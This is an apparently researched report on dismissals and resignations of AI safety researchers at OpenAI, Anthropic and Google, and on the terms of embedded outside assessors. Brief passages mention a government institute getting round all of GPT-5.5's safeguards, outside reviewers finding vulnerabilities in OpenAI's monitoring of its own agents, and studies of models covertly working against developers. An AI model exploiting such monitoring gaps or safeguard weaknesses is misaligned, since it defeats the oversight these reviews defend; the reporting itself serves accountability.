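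On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They said OpenAI had been writing its rules for the METR inquiry while the inquiry was under way. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as promised, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

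OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and declined to discuss individual cases in detail. They agreed that the industry must keep models monitorable. OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

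Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be quick so that the models could ship on time.

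### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the company can read the policies that OpenAI says the three broke, or the investigators' findings. Even OpenAI may be unable to recover the disappearing messages. The researchers mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they say nobody raised with them. If the rumour reflects OpenAI's real reason, they have had no chance to answer it. If it doesn't, somebody at OpenAI may be damaging their reputations with a false story.

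OpenAI's account has some points in its favour. The company had tolerated a lot of criticism. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition for pacing, and there is no public sign that the company set out to punish them. The firings were also certain to look bad. Koch et al. (2026) noted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that they came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord committing it to work with an outside evaluator. A company that cared only about its image would probably have waited.

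Some points also favour the researchers' account. OpenAI's explanation has stayed vague, and its emphasis has changed. Wang says the company fired her over the email access, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not a problem. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and METR has since hired him.

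All three were prominent advocates of safety, which is weaker evidence that OpenAI targeted critics than it appears. If one employee in ten were an outspoken safety critic and OpenAI had picked three people at random, the chance that all three were critics would be one in 1,000. But the investigation apparently focused on people who dealt with Greenblatt, and those were mostly safety researchers. If 18 of 20 such people were critics, an unbiased inquiry that faulted three of them would fault only critics 72% of the time.

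Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use the setting, finding it should raise a 10% suspicion that someone is a leaker to only about 14%. OpenAI still has a fair complaint, because once work conversations disappear, the company cannot review them and an employee cannot use them as a defence.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

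OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Izmailov has said little in public about it.

Aschenbrenner worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He gave his account in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign governments were far too weak. After a security incident he sent it to board members, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. When OpenAI later investigated him for leaking, he says, its staff also asked about his views on AI and his team's loyalty to the company.

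The supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for sharing the document if he had not written the security memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

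If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he may have broken a rule and still have suffered retaliation. A company can find a real breach and punish it more harshly because it considers the person a nuisance. Many disputes probably involve both a breach and retaliation, so proving the breach does not rule out retaliation.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they absorb from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied that unless Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, she would work out a date for leaving. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal mailing list.

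On 2 December a manager emailed Gebru to say that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of her message to the list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Her colleagues checked the review system's records and reported that nearly half of papers arrived with a day's notice or less.

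Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. On the day it fired her, Google announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures and reviewing research.

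### Five questions for telling enforcement from retaliation

When a company dismisses a critic for breaking a confidentiality rule, it matters whether the rule was written down and whether the person knew about it. A company that explains a rule only after someone has broken it can adjust the rule to fit that person.

The most informative question is whether the company treated people who weren't critics the same way. Retaliation means the person would have kept the job, or received a lighter penalty, if they had kept quiet. The closest available evidence is what happened to colleagues who did the same thing but hadn't criticized the company.

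**Did the company give its reasons in writing?** A written reason is hard to change later, and it gives the accused something definite to answer. A company may have good grounds for keeping the details of a dismissal from the public, but these don't apply to the person it dismissed.

**Who judged?** An executive whose decisions the employee has criticised may be honest, but cannot easily show it.

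**Was there an appeal?** Investigators make mistakes, especially when they are hunting for a leaker and have found somebody with unusual contacts.

Poor answers to the last three questions give outsiders less reason to take the company's word, but they don't prove retaliation, because companies also mishandle the dismissals of guilty people.

| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Gebru, 2020 | Mitchell, 2021 |
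|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule written and known? | Disputed; the policies are not public | Staff had a duty of confidentiality, but he says sharing such papers was normal | The two-week rule existed, but the dismissal email relied on a vaguer standard for managers | Almost certainly |
| Others treated alike? | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not for late papers; unknown for critical emails | Unknown |
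| Reasons in writing? | No, according to the three | He says they were specific; unclear whether in writing | Yes, in a short email | Google told the press; what it told her is not public |
| Who judged? | Company investigators and executives | Company investigators and executives | Managers whose decision on her paper she was contesting | Google's own review |
| Appeal? | None known | None known | None known | None known |

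Izmailov's case has no column because the public record doesn't answer any of the questions.

Gebru's case has the strongest sign of a pretext, because Google held her to a deadline that it apparently let others miss. But she had offered to leave on certain conditions, and Google could have declined them without retaliating. Ending her employment at once over an email of complaint is much harder to defend. Mitchell's is the clearest case of a real rule, since almost no company would let an employee take colleagues' private data. But nobody outside Google knows whether it would have fired a manager who hadn't criticized it for the same thing.

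The dispute over the October dismissals can't be settled, but OpenAI could show whether it treated the three people it fired the same as others without revealing secrets. Its investigators also questioned other people. OpenAI could say how many others had used Signal for work or contacted outside safety groups without approval, and what penalties they received. If it had warned ten people and fired three, for example, it would need to explain what those three did that was worse.

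The researchers' letter is the closest thing to an appeal in any of these cases. They sent it to the bodies responsible for overseeing safety, but the company's research leaders answered it. It is not publicly known whether the board's committee itself looked at the evidence.

### Whether visible punishment silences colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. That is second-hand evidence from a party to the dispute. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may be afraid, or they may know something they are not free to say.

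Research gives more support to the general worry that dismissals discourage complaints than to any estimate of how large the effect is. In a 2021 paper, the accounting researchers Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly. This suggests that fear of dismissal normally holds some complaints back, though it doesn't show how people react to seeing a particular colleague escorted out by security.

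Surveys probably exaggerate how much the threat of retaliation affects whether people report wrongdoing. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering nearly 19,000 people and found that circumstances such as this threat predicted what people said they would do about wrongdoing better than what they actually did.

Punishment doesn't always frighten onlookers. The management scholar Linda Treviño argued in 1992 that colleagues judge whether a punishment was fair, and that one they consider deserved can strengthen their respect for a rule. If so, OpenAI's silence about its reasons may do more damage than the dismissals. Colleagues can't learn from what the three did if it was serious, and can only guess which ordinary behaviour is now dangerous if it wasn't. A cautious researcher would then avoid everything the three were known for, including legitimate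 work with METR.

A company could measure whether dismissing a critic discourages others from speaking up. If reviewers write down their concerns before each release, it can compare the number per reviewer in the months before and after the dismissal. A sharp fall, with no improvement in the models, would suggest that reviewers had become less willing to raise concerns.

### What companies may reasonably keep secret

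A sentence describing a new model design can save a rival months of work. Spies are also a threat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Secrecy can also serve safety. If a design makes models stronger but harder to monitor, publishing the details would help other companies copy it, which the three researchers were trying to prevent. Aschenbrenner's main complaint was that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely.

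Critics of a company can't expect to be exempt from its confidentiality rules. A researcher who gave a journalist the design of an unreleased model would deserve dismissal, even if they were right about the risks. But because a company can use these rules to dismiss critics, it should make the rules easy to follow and its penalties easy to check.

The first step is to list what counts as secret. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access like an employee's, it told its own staff to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. A list is much clearer than a general duty to handle sensitive information properly, because an employee can check it before a conversation. It will miss some things, so the company also needs to name someone who answers questions within a day or two. Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal himself. If a second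 person had approved the result, neither he nor OpenAI would have to rely on his memory of what he removed.

Staff also need an approved way to talk to outsiders. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, allows confidential discussions only with authorised staff and requires a record of formal ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Such a record would have protected Korbak if his messages were as innocent as he says. But people speak less freely on the record, and a company that chooses who may speak can leave out its critics, which was one objection in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Staff who think an assessor is getting too little access therefore need a confidential route to the board's safety committee. Work phones would also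 help, because investigators could examine company messages without asking anyone to unlock a personal phone.

A company that changes its rules during a crisis should normally give a written warning for a first breach, unless someone deliberately passed on a listed secret. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so adopting this rule would only put in writing what it claims to do already.

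Before dismissing anyone whose job includes criticising the company's safety decisions, executives could send the case to an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge, with clearance to see the evidence. The employee would get the accusation in writing and a few days to reply. The reviewer would check how the company had treated others and publish only the answers to the five questions. This would delay a dismissal by a week or two, but the company could protect its secrets in the meantime by suspending the person's access.

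OpenAI could still do this for the October dismissals. It says it keeps employment matters private, but Balesni has publicly invited the company to send the three its concerns in writing, so there seems to be little privacy left to protect.

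## Keeping critical staff, and why they leave

Most of the safety critics who have left AI companies resigned. Companies could prevent some of these departures, and research in other industries gives some idea of how.

### Voice and turnover in hospitals and restaurants

In a 1986 study of 111 general hospitals, the management researcher Daniel Spencer compared the number of channels each hospital gave staff for raising problems, such as grievance procedures and suggestion schemes, with how many people left voluntarily. Hospitals with more channels kept more of their staff, whether or not the staff had a union. The study can't show that the channels were the cause, since well-run hospitals probably have both more channels and better working conditions. It also doesn't show whether anybody acted on the problems staff raised.

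In a 2013 study of more than 100 restaurants in one chain, Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert measured how much staff spoke up to their managers and how many people then left. More speaking up tended to go with lower turnover under managers who were open to change, took part in decisions above their own level and could get resources, and with higher turnover under managers who lacked those things. A company that averaged across all its teams might therefore find no link between speaking up and leaving, although the link was strong in both kinds of team.

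Restaurants lose staff quickly and for many reasons, so the size of the effect won't carry over to AI companies, but the pattern probably will. A safety researcher often has a sympathetic team leader who can't change a release date. If a company gives that team another channel for objections but gives its leader no more power, more people could leave, because they would find out sooner that objecting changes nothing.

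### Why people left in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February over the company's decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay quoted by Scripps News, she argued that users had given ChatGPT an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would reward the company for exploiting it. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the promises to weaken, according to Tech Brew (2026). She did not oppose all advertising, and she suggested safeguards that OpenAI could have adopted, such as independent oversight of user data.

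Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same month with plans to study poetry. His complaint was less specific. He wrote in his letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but he did not name a decision. Anthropic may know more from private conversations, but a manager could not work out from the letter what to change.

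David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture was more specific. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, and that it relied on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted the industry to learn from nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The company could have addressed much of his criticism by leaving more time between launches and giving nuclear and aviation experts a say in them.

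Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a post that accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He wanted the leading companies, at a minimum, to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop more capable ones. Anthropic could sign such an agreement only if other companies also took part.

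Coxon left Anthropic despite its open debate and his planned move to safety research, the work that worried researchers usually ask for. TIME's interview with him, reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks made candid discussion difficult. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that a week before he quit, he had arranged to move there from pretraining.

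Managers would have struggled to foresee Coxon's resignation. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he wasn't known as especially vocal about safety and that a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". In 2008 Burris, Detert and Dan Chiaburu found that employees who had mentally detached from their employer spoke up less. A company that watches only its most vocal critics may therefore miss the people closest to leaving.

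Joe Benton and Josh Engels left because they thought they could do more elsewhere, and both joined the evaluator METR in late summer. Benton doubted that political support for restraint would come "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies" (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton, 2026). Engels had enjoyed his work on Google DeepMind's safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*.

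| | Employer | Main stated reason | Could the company have addressed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig | OpenAI | A decision she opposed | Yes, by changing the plan or adding oversight |
| Sharma | Anthropic | Culture | Perhaps, but he named no decision |
| Robinson | OpenAI | Culture, especially speed | Largely, at the price of slower launches |
| Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | The race to superintelligence | Not alone |
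| Benton | Anthropic | More use outside | Partly, by letting outsiders see more |
| Engels | Google DeepMind | More use outside | Probably not |

These reasons come from public statements, which people write partly to persuade, so they may leave out exhaustion or a better job offer. People who resign over a decision but want to work in the industry again may say nothing, so these reasons probably underrepresent objections that a company could have met.

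### What a company can offer

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his statement. Fortune later reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. A company could avoid this kind of dispute by reporting to its board each quarter how much computing time the safety teams asked for and how much they got. More resources would have addressed Leike's complaint, but nobody listed in the table asked for them.

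If the restaurant study is a guide, authority matters more. Robinson oversaw the safety reports, which gave him a close view of each launch but apparently no power to stop one. A company could let its senior safety staff delay a release by, say, ten working days, twice a year, without anyone's agreement. Executives would still make the final decision, and the limit would discourage staff from using the delays lightly. Ten days can matter commercially, since Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes launch models in the same week, and that cost would also make the power credible to the staff who hold it.

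Letting staff publish more freely is a relatively inexpensive way to keep critics. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because the company reviewed his writing from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on subjects he cared about. Most such writing contains no trade secrets. A company could promise to answer requests to publish within two weeks, and to object only to the release of listed secrets, not to embarrassing conclusions.

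Shares that staff lose if they leave before the shares *vest*, or become theirs outright, help a company keep people but discourage them from speaking honestly. Suppose an engineer has $2 million of unvested shares and thinks a strong objection would raise the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. Objecting would then cost the engineer $100,000 on average, and most people would hesitate to give up that much to raise a worry that might be mistaken. Companies can reduce the sum at stake by having shares vest monthly, or by promising that anyone dismissed without misconduct keeps the next year's shares.

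According to Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, new staff there had to wait six months for their first shares. OpenAI ended its own six-month wait in December 2025. Anthropic's wait did not stop Coxon from leaving, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. A colleague without them might have stayed quietly for another two months, though a company gains very little from keeping a critic that way.

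Exit interviews come too late to keep the person leaving, but they may help a company keep others. It is hard to get honest answers from somebody who still needs a reference. In a small 1985 study, Zarandona and Camuso compared the reasons people gave for leaving at their exit interview with the reasons they gave 18 months later. At the exit interview, 38% blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisor. Later, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisor. So a company should have an outsider ask again after a year, and should send any answers about safety to the board's safety committee instead of the departing person's manager.

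### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts gave departing staff a strong reason not to answer such questions in public. The contracts forbade them ever to criticise the company, or even to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested shares, which for many employees were most of what they owned.

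Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign an exit agreement that banned criticism of the company. He expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman wrote the next day that he had not known about them and was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing the terms, some of them signed by senior executives, including Altman. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

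The contracts probably worked without OpenAI ever enforcing them, because the possibility of enforcement was enough to deter people from speaking. They also weakened the position of current employees, since a threat to quit carries less weight when the employee would have to stay silent after leaving. Removing the clauses made it easier to leave, which gave employees' objections more force, as Hirschman described.

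### A critic who stayed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were more worried. Hubinger had also managed Benton, who left.

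The strength of someone's fears is a poor guide to whether they will leave. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the difference between Coxon and Hubinger to one argument, that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon found this too weak a reason to keep working, while Hubinger apparently finds it good enough.

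Hubinger's job may also help explain why he stays. In *evhub's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that a core responsibility of his team was to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he invited the public to suggest some. He promised to read every reply but warned that he would probably not answer, to avoid revealing anything private. His team also wrote the internal review of the 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic published that review. Few employees are asked to criticize their employer, see some of that criticism published and can say in public that the employer has no plan.

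One commenter in the thread doubted that the team would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. The doubt is fair, because Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon did not contradict any of the company's release decisions. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, Hubinger wrote soon afterwards that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's risk report had concluded, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has tolerated a senior employee who says the industry is on a dangerous course, but nobody outside knows how it would treat one who said publicly that its next model was unfit for release.

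Hubinger also has an interest in thinking well of Anthropic because he works there. He acknowledges this on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, where he calls the company "very good" and tells readers to take that as they will.

### Bengio's argument for leaving

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the non-profit LawZero to build safer AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). His conclusion depends on several claims, some much stronger than others.

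He claims that neither the United States, China, nor any company is prepared to build very advanced AI safely. Many of the people he is addressing, including Hubinger, agree, so the dispute is about what follows from that claim.

He also writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this can't help a researcher decide whether to stay or leave, because both carry some risk and the researcher needs to know which carries less.

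Much then depends on his claim that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Safety work that doesn't slow the race can still make each model less dangerous, unless it also brings releases forward. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in each month it is on sale, and a better monitor would halve this. A model released today with the monitor has roughly a 12% chance of an incident over the coming year. Without the monitor, the risk over that year is the same if the company waits six months to release the model, and higher if it waits less. Building the monitor therefore does harm only if the company would otherwise have delayed the release by more than six months. Companies that launch a model every few weeks probably wouldn't wait that long.

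The calculation leaves out the money and confidence that each release brings to the race towards more dangerous models, which is Bengio's main worry. That concern applies more strongly to people like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to join a frontier lab, arguing that its main product is research that speeds up the arrival of superhuman machines. That argument is hard for someone training models to answer, except by saying that a rival would hire someone equally good.

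Bengio rejects that reply. He thinks shareholders and competition do constrain executives, but that executives have more choice than they admit. He also does not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. If he is right, researchers inside the companies can't count on anyone else to stop the race. But that is a reason to resign only if resignations change what executives or governments do.

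Coxon's resignation seemed to have an effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk and, within days, calls for a slowdown from the heads of several companies. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But OpenAI had begun training a model more powerful than Astra on 28 August, and there is no sign that it stopped. Later resignations may attract less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023 by more senior or better-known people, none of which reached as many people. Coxon spoke weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and the next person to resign may not have such timing.

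Bengio's claim that there is useful work elsewhere is better supported. He writes that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero and that METR was hiring. He is also recruiting, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But independent organisations lack access to the newest models and internal records, and they could not quickly hire hundreds of people.

He is most persuasive when he writes that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. People who leave can deceive themselves too, but most of the financial incentives currently favor staying, so those who stay have more reason to distrust their own arguments.

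Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all employees' access to information and resources the public lacks. This access matters more than he suggests, because if a company lost control of its systems in secret, as Benton warned, only those who had stayed could raise the alarm. Staff who remained at OpenAI could also argue for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it is not known who did.

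Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for working inside an AI company when he joined Anthropic to help design the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepted that the danger was severe and that his work would support a company building the technology, but thought he might do more good there than anywhere else. He also listed reasons he would leave, including losing his freedom to speak or coming to see the risks as worse. Other researchers could do the same, since people who write down their limits before they have shares and friends at a company are less likely to change them later.

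On the whole, Bengio's argument is stronger for people who make models more capable than for people who check them. It is also stronger for safety staff who have to keep quiet to stay, or who can't name a decision their work has changed.

### What the retention figures can show

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are about the best available, but they come from public career profiles and predate the events of 2026. They also cover all staff, so a company could have a high figure even if it had lost its safety team.

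The best-known figure for safety staff alone comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the risks of very advanced AI at OpenAI were still there. If each had a 15% chance of leaving in the period, four or five departures would be normal, so 14 is far beyond ordinary turnover. But the count comes from one former employee and depends on whom he included. Several departures also followed the end of the superalignment team, so the 14 people were not making separate judgements about the company. The co-founder John Schulman, one of those who left, went to Anthropic to do similar work.

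Public resignations are an even worse measure, because they partly reflect how free people are to talk. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company each year, and perhaps one would publicly explain why under the old OpenAI contracts, but five without them. The company would seem to be losing critics five times as fast, though only the contract had changed. The rise in public warnings since 2024 is therefore partly a sign of progress, and a company with no public resignations may have frightened its former staff into silence.

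No large AI company publishes how long its critics stay. A company could work this out from the written concerns that reviewers submit before a release. Suppose 40 of 200 reviewers recorded a serious objection last year, and 10 of those 40 have since left (25%), compared with 16 of the other 160 (10%). The difference could mean only that worried people are more likely to leave, so the company should also compare critics who received a reasoned answer with those who did not. If 3 of the 24 who received one left (about 13%), and 7 of the 16 who received none left (about 44%), that would suggest that reasoned answers help keep critics.

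With numbers this small, two or three people leaving for unrelated reasons could account for much of the gap. Managers may also find it easier to answer the objections of people who were content anyway. After several releases, the comparison would still be more useful than any figure now public. The board should see it without names, because a list of people who object and might leave would be easy to misuse.

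## Outside assessors working inside the company

An *embedded assessor* is an outside reviewer who works with an AI company's internal systems and staff for a period. In principle, such a reviewer could have both the internal evidence that critics lose when they resign and the independence that employees lack because the company pays them. Whether the reviewer can dissent depends largely on the contract, which sets what they may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

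### From testing models to working on site

Most outside evaluators have tested models by sending them questions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues called this *black-box* access. With *white-box* access, an evaluator can also inspect and modify the model's inner workings. *Outside-the-box* access includes documents, training data, code and the company's own test results. Release decisions depend heavily on this last kind of evidence, because monitors and training records are not part of the model.

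The time reviewers get before a release also varies. Some have had no access, others less than a week, and a few more than 20 working days. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round all of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

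METR had already tried something broader for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR used this access to assess the risks from agents that the companies were running internally, which tests of released products would not cover.

### The arrangements of 2026

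OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices for two different projects in the summer of 2026, and they are easy to confuse.

The first was a pilot review of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified the fixes.

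The second was METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company can therefore limit an inquiry by limiting its time, even if it hands over a great deal of evidence.

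In October METR assigned a team of six to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which sells tools for examining what happens inside a model.

| | Team and length | Subject | Access | Publication |
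|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people | How far AI speeds up research | Similar to an employee's, except for listed secrets | METR published an assessment |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One person each, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models, data and records; staff on an approved list | Two reports; OpenAI may redact, and Apollo may explain the effect |
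| METR at OpenAI, from November | First phase covers one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says assessors may publish findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
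| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Debugging and monitoring of training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Altman's pledge and the November terms

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thought only two could really talk to employees. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October called the agreements a retreat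 from Altman's promise.

OpenAI's announcement of the agreements, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and linked the work to the White House accord the company had signed. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

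Transluce had reason to be polite, but it writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access, though greater than outside evaluators have generally had, "is not comparable" to an employee's. On a plain reading, OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. It still could, since these pilots are short, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader one in early 2027.

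An employee's access may be the wrong standard. A new engineer at a large company usually sees only what the job requires, and an assessor checking a safety claim may need more than that in one area and far less in others. The phrase was useful because the public could understand it and hold Altman to it.

### Who chooses and who pays

OpenAI selected the four organisations and must approve each person Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. Doing this quietly would be harder if the company had to give the assessor written reasons for each refusal and the assessor could publish the number of people refused.

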